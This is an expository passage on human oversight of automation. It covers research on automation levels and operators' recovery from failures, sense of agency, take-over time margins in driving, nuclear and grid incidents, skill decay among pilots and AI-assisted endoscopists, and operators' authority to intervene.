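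By 2014 there were enough such experiments for a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Wickens, Onnasch and others pooled 18 of them, as *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* describes. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation. A system has a higher degree if it does more of the work at a given stage, or if it goes beyond collecting and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions. More automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with worse performance after a failure and poorer situation awareness. They called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

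The meta-analysis measured these links with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1, when more automation always goes with lower scores, to 1, when it always goes with higher ones. The average was 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after a failure and −0.29 for situation awareness. The harm seemed most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. Because tau uses only rankings, it shows how consistently scores rise or fall with automation, but not by how many seconds or errors.

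In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students in Australia direct simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. Thirty pairs of aircraft were on course to come too close together. For half of the students, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would conflict and, if so, moved one of them. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. The automation missed the same six conflicts in both groups. These failures were silent because the screen continued to show that the automation was active.

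The students with more automation took about 12 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the automation had missed, but they did not resolve significantly fewer of them. Students with less automation also intervened more often when aircraft were going to pass safely, so they may have been faster partly because they were more ready to act.

The experiment also tested whether a system could predict when its operator would struggle. Every three minutes, the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. They were 1.75 times less likely to resolve the next missed conflict when their workload was one point above their own average, and 1.4 times less likely when their fatigue was. They were 1.36 times more likely to resolve it when their trust was higher than usual, although in the team's earlier study rising trust had slowed people down and workload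 had made no difference. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that several of the earlier results did not replicate. There is therefore little firm evidence for adjusting a system's level of automation according to such ratings.

The automation in the experiment also missed a fifth of all conflicts, which makes it far less reliable than most equipment in service. Students who have caught one miss will look for the next, while an operator may work for years without seeing a failure. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the two kinds of automation differ than of how well people notice a failure they have no reason to expect.

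### Do professional crews show the same effect?

Most of this evidence comes from students doing tasks they had only just learned. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubt that it applies to professionals in complex work, though they accept that the pattern may hold for simple work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students, and that those four showed little of the trade-off. But their table gives a result for taking back the automated task for only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers that found no effect. A single null result cannot show that professionals are unaffected.

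Jamieson and Skraaning also analysed data of their own in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), from an experiment with eight licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant. The crews carried out procedures manually and with three increasing degrees of computer support. During each scenario a relief valve stuck open, as one had at Three Mile Island, and the crew had to close another valve to stop the loss of coolant. The crews' measured situation awareness rose with automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that crews with more automation would understand less of what was happening and handle the fault worse. The expected effects on workload and on handling the fault did not appear.

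Other simulator studies had similar results. The slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describe a 2009 study in which automation took a plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers found 17 moments in the data when operators had probably lost track, had experts examine them, and concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. In another study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect how people dealt with failures. According to the slides, most participants in that study were engineers rather than licensed operators, so it provides little evidence about professional crews.

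Wickens and colleagues replied that the 2020 paper had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. Their main objection was that a valve in the plant failed, but the automation, a computer system that guided the crews through their procedures, kept working. A system that helps people manage faults, and does not itself fail, might well help them more when it does more. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefits of automation with its costs.

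They also objected to how the study measured situation awareness. At the end of each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The measure may therefore have captured general knowledge of the plant more than awareness of its state at the time.

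Another weakness is that there were only eight crews. With that number, a comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is somewhat larger than one standard deviation of the differences between individual crews. The 12-second delay among the Australian students was less than half a standard deviation, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because each crew worked in every condition. Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios, which gave the test more power, and again found no effect on response time or performance. This weakens the objection about sample size but does not address the objection about what failed.

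### What could reconcile the findings

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a failure. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* that definitions can be too narrow or too broad, and use three aviation events to challenge narrow ones. On the 737 MAX, for example, MCAS worked as programmed but acted on a false sensor reading. A definition that counts only broken automation would leave out one of the most serious failures pilots have faced. But a stuck valve with a working procedure system is a different problem, because the crew still has its usual help, whereas the Australian students had to do what the automation normally did for them.

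The participants may also matter. Students understand a simulated task only from doing it, so automating the task removes their only source of understanding. Licensed operators bring years of knowledge to the simulator and work in crews, so one person can follow the plant while another follows the procedure. The amount there is to monitor could matter too. If a computer takes over the steps of a procedure, operators in a nuclear control room can use the freed time to study many other readings, while participants in a simple laboratory task may have little left to do but wait.

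Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear plants, and got the opposite result on situation awareness from Jamieson and Skraaning. More automation improved performance and reduced mental workload, but it lowered situation awareness. Since both experiments automated procedures in the same industry, the difference may be due to how the researchers measured awareness or whom they tested.

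Studies of partly automated cars also disagree about drivers' workload. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found that partial automation pushed workload to unsuitable levels, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

A better test would put the same professional crews in the same simulator and vary what goes wrong. In some runs a valve would stick, and in others the procedure system would skip a step or recommend a wrong one. If the trade-off appeared only when the procedure system failed, both sides would have been right about their own experiments. For now, there is good evidence that more automation slows people's recovery from its failures in simple tasks, but too little to say how far this applies to trained crews. Accident records show that experienced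 crews sometimes lose track of their automation, but not whether this would have happened less often with less automation.

### Feeling in control

As the degree of automation increased, the crews in the nuclear simulator reported poorer cooperation with it and more difficulty with being out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning included these ratings in their slides. Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings deserved more weight because they addressed the question most directly. But the crews' measured performance had not fallen, so either the measurements missed something or the operators felt less in control than they were.

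The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. Psychologists can measure it by asking people about it directly or by having them estimate the delay between an action and its result. People perceive this delay as shorter than it is when the action is deliberate, an illusion called intentional binding. A longer estimate of the same delay therefore suggests a weaker sense of agency.

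Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues used both measures in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), with 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA who had no particular expertise in flying. Each participant supervised a simulated aircraft whose heading had to be changed when another aircraft blocked its path. At the lowest of four levels of automation, the participant chose the new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. At the second level the computer chose the heading, and at the third it also set it. At the highest level the computer did everything and the participant only watched.

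After each conflict, a message appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command took effect, and participants estimated the delay. Their estimates grew longer with each step up in automation, except at the shortest delay, where the level of automation made no significant difference. They also rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, and these ratings fell with each step up. People who only pressed the button to engage the computer's choice felt less responsible than those who had chosen the heading themselves.

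The experiment has some weaknesses. At the highest level there was no button press, so participants timed the delay from a light and a sound, which is not quite the same judgement. Each person also gave only one rating of control per level. Participants could see which steps the computer was doing, so their ratings may partly accurately describe how the work was divided.

People's feelings can be badly wrong when they cannot see the division of work. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, asked people to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar with a joystick. Without telling them, a computer reduced their errors by a set percentage. If a is the share of the error that it removed, the position of the cursor was

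cursor = target + (1 − a)(joystick − target)

where "joystick" means the place where the cursor would have been without the computer. With a at 0.9, moving the joystick 100 pixels off target moved the cursor only 10 pixels off. At full automation, the joystick did nothing, and the cursor followed the target perfectly.

In each of two experiments, thirty people rated how much they felt the cursor was under their control. They felt more in control when the computer removed a third of their error than when it removed none. Their sense of control began to decline only when automation exceeded 90%, which left their own movements with less than a tenth of their normal effect on the cursor's position relative to the target.

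In another condition the computer gave each joystick movement away from the target 1.66 times its usual effect on the cursor. The joystick therefore had more influence, yet people felt less in control than they did without the computer. Their ratings seem to have followed how well the task was going more than how much difference their actions made.

Feeling in control is weak evidence of being in control. While a machine does what its operator wants, the operator may be unable to tell whether it is responding to their input or would have done the same thing without it. For example, a driver may feel in charge of a car that steers itself around a bend, as long as they turn the wheel the same way. They would find out whether the wheel controls the car only when they wanted to go somewhere else.

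The two experiments are compatible because they gave people different things to do. Berberian's participants could see that they had fewer tasks at each successive level of automation, while Ueda's kept moving the joystick and did not know that the computer was helping. Berberian and colleagues left open whether people who feel more in control also perform better. Ueda and colleagues suggest that a small contribution to a continuous task may be enough to maintain operators' sense of agency while automation improves the result. That could be dangerous for an operator who may have to overrule the computer. At 90% automation, they would have to move the joystick ten times as far as usual to take the cursor off the computer's chosen path, and they would not have learned this from using the system.

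## Whether there is enough time

An operator who has a working control and knows which way to move it may still be too late. The time margin is the difference between the time available to prevent harm and the time the operator needs:

time margin = time available − (time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act)

The time to act includes the time it takes to reach the control and for the control to take effect. The driver who needed 3 seconds to respond but had to brake within 1.9 seconds had a margin of −1.1 seconds.

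The time available depends on how fast the process is moving and how far it is from its safe limits. The time needed depends on the people, their displays and the layout of the workplace, and designers tend to underestimate it. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, warned that switching off the automation and taking manual control may be harder than it looks, because people first have to work out what has gone wrong, and recovering control sometimes takes them much longer than the designers expect.

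### Manual actions during a fire at a nuclear plant

American nuclear regulators have had to decide when manual action by staff can replace a fire barrier. Their rules require plants to protect at least one set of the equipment that keeps the reactor safely shut down. If two redundant sets are in the same fire area, a plant can separate them with a barrier that resists fire for three hours. If it adds fire detectors and automatic extinguishing equipment, it can instead use a one-hour barrier or a gap of more than 20 feet with nothing combustible in it. Some plants asked for exemptions so they could send staff to open valves or switch breakers by hand instead.

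The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) sets out how to judge such requests. An action is feasible if people can complete it in the time available. One success in three attempts is enough to show that. An action is reliable if different crews can complete it repeatedly, with a high success rate, under the varying conditions of a real fire.

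Suppose a fire closes a valve that supplies cooling water, and someone must reopen it within 30 minutes of the first alarm. In a drill, the crew takes 4 minutes to detect the problem, 8 to diagnose it and decide what to do, 6 to reach the valve, and 7 to open it by hand and check the flow. That adds up to 25 minutes and leaves a margin of 5. The action is feasible, but the drill does not show that it is reliable.

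Crews differ in strength, memory, teamwork and how they react to smoke or time pressure. Suppose the four times vary between crews with standard deviations of 1, 3, 1 and 2 minutes. If the times vary independently and follow a bell curve, the total has a standard deviation of √(1 + 9 + 1 + 4), or about 3.9 minutes, and roughly one crew in ten will need more than half an hour. If crews that are slow at one step are slow at all of them, the standard deviation rises to 7 minutes and nearly one crew in four will take too long.

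A real fire can also add delays that the drill left out. The NRC's examples include a locked door, a stiff handwheel, fire hoses across the route, and the time to put on protective clothing. The person who must open the valve may be on the far side of the plant when the alarm sounds. The fire may spread faster than the analysts assumed, which shortens the 30 minutes.

The NRC therefore wants plants to show that there is extra time to cover these uncertainties. They must also show that the crew will have the necessary instruments, tools, communications, procedures and training, and enough staff without counting the fire brigade. One plant's evaluation, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, is 98 pages long and includes estimates of how quickly the smoke detectors respond, photographs of the equipment and sketches of each fire area.

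The amount of analysis needed depends on the time margin. If the crew has several hours for a simple task, a short justification is enough. If it has tens of minutes at most for a complicated one, the NRC accepts that a yes-or-no assessment by these criteria may be impossible.

The NRC measures the time available from when the operators receive a cue, such as an alarm. If automation has been compensating for a fault, as an autopilot does when ice pulls an aircraft to one side, much of the time to intervene may have passed before the operators receive that cue.

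### How quickly drivers take over

Drivers of partly automated cars may have only seconds to intervene. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined take-over time as the time from a take-over request or a critical event on the road to the driver's intervention by steering, braking or pressing a button.

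The studies reported 520 average times for different experimental conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. That standard deviation measures variation among the averages, so it understates the variation among individual drivers. In the experiment with the longest average, the car gave a 60-second countdown, and drivers' times had a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. Drivers' times generally varied more in conditions with longer averages.

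Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same studies, which shows more directly what lengthens the response.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Looking at something else, hands free | 0.29 seconds longer |
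| Second take-over instead of first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Alert by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone | 1.41 seconds shorter |

The results for closed eyes and for the type of alert come from five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, because they check their mirrors or adjust their seat first. A long take-over time may therefore reflect a lack of hurry more than a lack of ability, so a designer cannot treat 2.72 seconds as a fixed human limit and subtract it from the time available.

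The experiments could make drivers look faster than they would be on the road, because most studies tested the same people repeatedly and the averages left out drivers who never responded. But nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers may feel less need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues point out that the risk of collision depends on the slowest responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their averages cannot show how much time is safe.

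### A hand on the wheel

Take-over time ends at the driver's first action, which may come well before they have the car under control. In many studies, turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way counted as that action. A startled driver can do either without knowing whether there is a lorry in the next lane.

In some experiments, drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter take-over times were associated with harsher manoeuvres, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Hurrying may cause some of these crashes, but an emergency can also make a driver respond quickly and lead to a crash.

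The two meta-analyses differ on other effects. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they had to take account of other traffic, while the review of 51 studies found the opposite in both cases. Both found that drivers take longer to respond when they have more time, and respond sooner when the car alerts them.

### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

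*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version limited the systems to 60 km/h, and the version that came into force in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. When the system needs the driver, it must issue a "transition demand" with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and make it more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before it starts to bring the car to a stop.

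Ten seconds is more than three times the average Zhang and colleagues found. An earlier review they cite also described 10 seconds as adequate, and another described anything under 7 seconds as too short for a fully distracted driver.

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, normally the maximum the regulation allows for this kind of stop, it needs another 163 metres. For an event the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it, which here means at least 520 metres ahead.

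Under the regulation, drivers may get less than 10 seconds' warning of a hazard. For an unexpected event, the system has to issue the demand only when it detects the event. It must keep driving while it waits for the driver, and must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping immediately and the system may be unable to meet the other requirements, so drivers can count on the 10 seconds only while the automation can still drive.

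Under the regulation, taking hold of the wheel in response to a demand switches the system off only if the system confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking mainly at the road ahead or in the mirrors. Drivers can also override the system by steering, or by using the pedals while holding the wheel. The attention check keeps a driver from switching the system off by grabbing the wheel while still reading, but a driver can pass it by looking at the road before they understand the traffic.

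The car's own screens must stop showing films or other entertainment as soon as the demand begins. This requirement does not cover handheld phones, although holding a device caused one of the longest delays in the experiments.

### Knight Capital

In stock trading, a computer can lose a firm millions of dollars while people are still looking for the fault. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of faulty trading.

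The fault was in a program that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Feldman's summary of the legal case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, explains that a technician failed to copy new code to one of the program's servers, and nobody checked. The old code on that server had once stopped sending orders when the customer's order was complete. Knight had since moved the function that did this and not retested the code, so the server kept sending orders.

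The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order penalising the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), gives the full account. Knight had no procedures for such an incident, so its staff tried to find the fault while the program went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been working. Those servers then began to run the old code too, which made the problem worse.

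Operators commonly deal with a faulty update by going back to the previous version. That failed here because the previous version was the source of the fault. The staff needed a correct diagnosis to choose the right repair, and the firm lost an average of about $10 million for every minute they spent looking for one. To limit its losses to $50 million, the firm would have had to detect the problem, diagnose it, choose a response and carry it out within about five minutes. With a prepared way to stop all orders, the staff could have diagnosed the fault afterwards.

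Advisor.ca reports that an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened. According to the SEC's order, the first arrived at about 8:01, almost an hour and a half before trading began at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The staff therefore had plenty of time to intervene before the first loss, but did not know they needed to.

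Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, the first the SEC (2013) had brought under its market access rule. One lesson the law firm WilmerHale draws from the case in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* is that trading firms need controls to halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. A panel of 49 experts investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European electricity grid operators, and published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the blackout as the first in Europe in which excessive voltage made generators disconnect one after another.

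Grid operators control voltage partly through reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Power lines tend to raise the voltage when they are lightly loaded, so the grid then needs more absorption. Spanish operators absorbed reactive power with shunt reactors, large coils that they connected and disconnected by hand.

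The operators had signs of trouble well before the collapse. Voltages began to vary significantly at 10:30, and power and voltage later oscillated across the grid. But pv magazine reports that the operators could not see in real time how far generators' reactive power differed from what the system needed.

The Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations by following an agreed procedure. The procedure also reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage, although the voltage stayed within the permitted range. During the oscillations the voltage had at times been too low, so the operators had disconnected some reactors. Reconnecting reactors helped stabilise the voltage until 12:32, when about 58% of total reactor capacity was in use.

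At 12:32:57, generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnected in the Granada area. Nineteen seconds later, generators supplying another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, two sites there disconnected 0.36 seconds apart. A further 928 megawatts of generation disconnected at 12:33:17. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected too, 24 seconds after the loss in Granada.

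Generators disconnect at high voltage to avoid damage. In Spain the voltage on the main grid could rise to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, but Meyer-Tien notes in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that generators could already switch off at 435 or 440. When they did, they stopped absorbing reactive power from the grid, so the voltage rose further and more of them disconnected.

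The grid's various controls responded at very different speeds, and some of the fast ones were no help.

| Control | How it responded | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shunt reactors | By hand, after an operator's decision | Operators had no time to connect the rest |
| Conventional generators | Automatically, but the rules did not specify how they should react to rapid changes | Their voltage control was not effective |
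| Renewable plants on a fixed setting | In proportion to their own output, whatever the voltage | They absorbed less when their output fell |
| Generators' protective switches | Automatically, within moments | They drove the voltage higher |
| Emergency disconnection of customers | Automatically | It could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage |

The separation from France came 24 seconds after the loss in Granada. If an operator had needed one minute to choose a reactor and connect it, the time margin would have been −36 seconds. Power Magazine similarly reports that operators did not have time for the decisions and processing needed to reconnect the reactors.

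The operators had two hours, counting from 10:30. But they could not tell from the early voltage changes that a collapse was coming, and the reactors they could use against high voltage would do harm if the voltage was low. They could have prevented the blackout only by preparing for a rapid rise while the voltage was still both rising and falling.

### When the margin is negative

If even a fast and well-prepared crew needs more time than is available, a person cannot be the safeguard, however good the control is and however much authority the operator has. Training or a better display can help only if it brings the time needed below the time available. Otherwise someone has to act earlier, or a machine has to act automatically.

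Operators can gain time by acting earlier, sometimes before they have diagnosed the problem. The NRC distinguishes reactive actions, which a crew takes after seeing and diagnosing a change in the plant, from preventive ones, which it takes as soon as it has located the fire. If the crew in the example could safely secure the valve without the 8 minutes of diagnosis, its margin would rise from 5 minutes to 13. On the Spanish grid, a lower voltage limit would have left more room before generators began to disconnect. The drawback of such precautions is that operators will sometimes intervene when nothing would have gone wrong.

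Automatic action must be fast and suit the problem. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, observed that Spain made little use of automatic switching for equipment such as shunt reactors. Automatic switches could have connected more reactors as the voltage rose. The automatic systems that did act either protected individual generators at the expense of the grid or disconnected customers, which tends to raise the voltage by reducing the load on the lines.

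Sheridan suggested that when people have only a short, well-defined time to act, automation should take control, at least to "buy time" for them to recover. He also asked how long it should wait before doing so. If it waits too long, it uses up the time left, and if it acts too soon, it takes control from someone who was about to respond correctly. The lane-keeping regulation sets a minimum wait of 10 seconds.

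Operators who are too late to prevent the first harm may still have time to limit further harm. At Knight's average rate of loss, stopping the program after ten minutes instead of 45 would have saved about $350 million.

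## Whether the operator has the skill and the right to act

An operator who has enough time to intervene also needs the skill and the decision authority to do so. Skill covers handling the controls and the mental work of keeping track, diagnosing and planning. Decision authority is the recognised right to intervene without first getting approval.

### Which flying skills fade

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published an experiment in which they trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees still scanned the instruments and handled the controls well, but they had lost much of their ability to recall procedures, keep track of their position and recognise abnormal situations.

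Airline pilots keep flying, but mostly through automation. To find out whether they lose the same abilities, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Only two ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. None practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer's route.

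The pilots mostly handled the aircraft well. While descending towards the airport without either aid, they strayed off course in one of 48 assignments, were more than 300 feet off their altitude in five, and were more than 10 knots off their speed in seven. With the autopilot on, they made the course error in no assignments, the altitude error in one and the speed error in four.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Only one made no significant error. Seven misidentified the point where they had to give up the landing if they could not see the runway, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards.

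The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. Nearly every pilot noticed a problem, but 12 of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter until they had left their assigned altitude, even though other altimeters in the cockpit were correct. When all the airspeed readings failed, as on Air France flight 447, 15 pilots followed the false speed until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

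About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more often also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow what the automation is doing. The correlation does not establish this, because less capable pilots might also be more easily distracted.

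The study did not test the same pilots earlier or compare them with pilots of less automated aircraft, so it cannot show that their skills had declined. Navigating from a chart may just be harder than holding a speed. But the 1971 experiment measured a loss of skill over time and found the same division between handling and mental skills, so forgetting is probably part of the explanation.

### How much practice matters

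Pilots retain their manual flying skills, but those skills become less precise. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 pilots whom a European airline had picked at random, rather than volunteers, who may be unusually confident in their flying. The pilots flew a simulated approach to Munich by hand, in gusty wind and under low cloud, after the autopilot and flight director had failed.

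| Group | Average age | Average flight hours | Landings flown in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or the years since flight school. Comparing these groups helps separate practice from age, because the short-haul captains were older than the long-haul first officers but had landed about seven times as often. However, the long-haul pilots flew the Airbus A340, while the short-haul pilots flew the A320. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) acknowledge in *Stirring the Pot* that this could have affected the results, although Airbus designed the two aircraft to handle alike.

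Loss of manual flying skill can leave pilots short of licensing standards. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) found that seven of 27 long-haul captains strayed further from the approach path than those standards allow, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers.

This result is compatible with the 747 study, which counted a pilot as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale. The licensing limit is one dot on that scale, so a pilot could exceed it without counting as off course. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) likewise reported that 30 airline pilots flew basic instrument manoeuvres below the standard for their licence. In earlier work by Gillen, pilots had overrated their flying skills, so pilots may not notice that they need practice.

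### Endoscopists after the introduction of AI

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

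The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In roughly the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

But other things changed at the same time, and the study had no comparison centres without AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not rule out an effect of workload, because the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting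 lists. The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, lower than their unaided rate before the AI arrived, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. This is also puzzling, because trials had generally found that AI raises detection. A busier schedule or a different mix of patients may have lowered detection both with and without AI, or doctors who had come to rely on the AI's markings may have missed growths it did not mark.

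Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of almost 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and focused. If so, they still had the skill but were not fully using it, and reminders or a different routine might help more than retraining.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, proposed that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination once a tool reliably does one. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of performance with and without it. In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori wrote that they had designed the study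 to generate hypotheses, and they called for rigorous trials.

Later evidence is mixed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports a prospective trial that measured how often doctors of different experience levels found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. A review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the research on deskilling inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. The Polish result is a good reason to monitor how doctors perform without AI, but it does not establish that AI made the doctors in that study worse.

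### When operators do not feel free to act

Operators can lose skill because they do not feel free to practice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid flying by hand because they do not want to set off alerts in their airline's flight-data monitoring. Airlines use this monitoring to make flying safer, but pilots who expect to get into trouble over small deviations will leave the autopilot on and lose the precision they need when it fails.

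Fear of blame can also delay an intervention. Suppose a needless shutdown costs a plant $100,000, and an accident that a shutdown would have prevented costs $10 million. Shutting down is then worthwhile for the plant whenever the chance of an accident is above about 1%. But if managers reprimand operators for needless shutdowns, and an operator dreads a reprimand a fifth as much as being blamed for an accident, that operator has a personal reason to wait until the chance is above about 17%. When the chance is between those two figures, the operator has a reason not to shut the plant down, even though they can and the plant would benefit.

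Production pressure and unclear authority made the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988 much worse. Fire destroyed the North Sea oil platform and killed 167 people. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipelines after the first explosion, which fed the fire. The staff there knew about the emergency and had a working control. By most accounts, they could see Piper Alpha burning but did not think they had the authority to stop production.

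Poor staffing can leave operators unable to use their formal right to act. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, list poor staffing, unclear roles, outdated procedures and night work among the "error traps" that lead operators into mistakes. They also cite an alarm guideline under which one operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour, or one every ten minutes. If three such alarms arrive together, two operators can start on the last one after ten minutes, but a single operator can start on it only after 20. Halving the crew to save money may therefore use up the operators' time margin even if the machine stays the same.

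Procedures can establish an operator's authority to act or leave it unclear. The US Army's Patriot air defence system has a history of firing on friendly forces. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, report that the Army's investigation found that training standards were missing and procedures for autonomous operation were unclear. In other workplaces, a person has the controls but no real choice about using them. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe automated systems that include humans only "to check a box", with no provision for their independent judgement.

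The principle of "just culture" in European aviation law is meant to reduce the fear of blame. Under it, Johnsen and Park explain, organisations should not punish front-line staff for actions that match their training and experience, but should still act on gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. This helps most with honest mistakes and near misses. It cannot remove the fear completely, because someone else decides afterwards whether an action was negligent.

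### The moral crumple zone

Operators can also be blamed for accidents they had little power to prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared their position to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame when a system fails, despite having had limited control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's cases include Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447.

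The operators at Three Mile Island did make the accident worse, although a misleading light and their training contributed to their mistake. Elish's idea is most useful for asking whether each party's share of the blame matches its share of the control.

In 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) write in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* that complacency and controllability were central to the investigation. The driver could brake and steer, and the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force if she had been watching the road instead of her phone. The board also criticised Uber for failing to supervise its drivers properly or guard against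 complacency. The company had earlier cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

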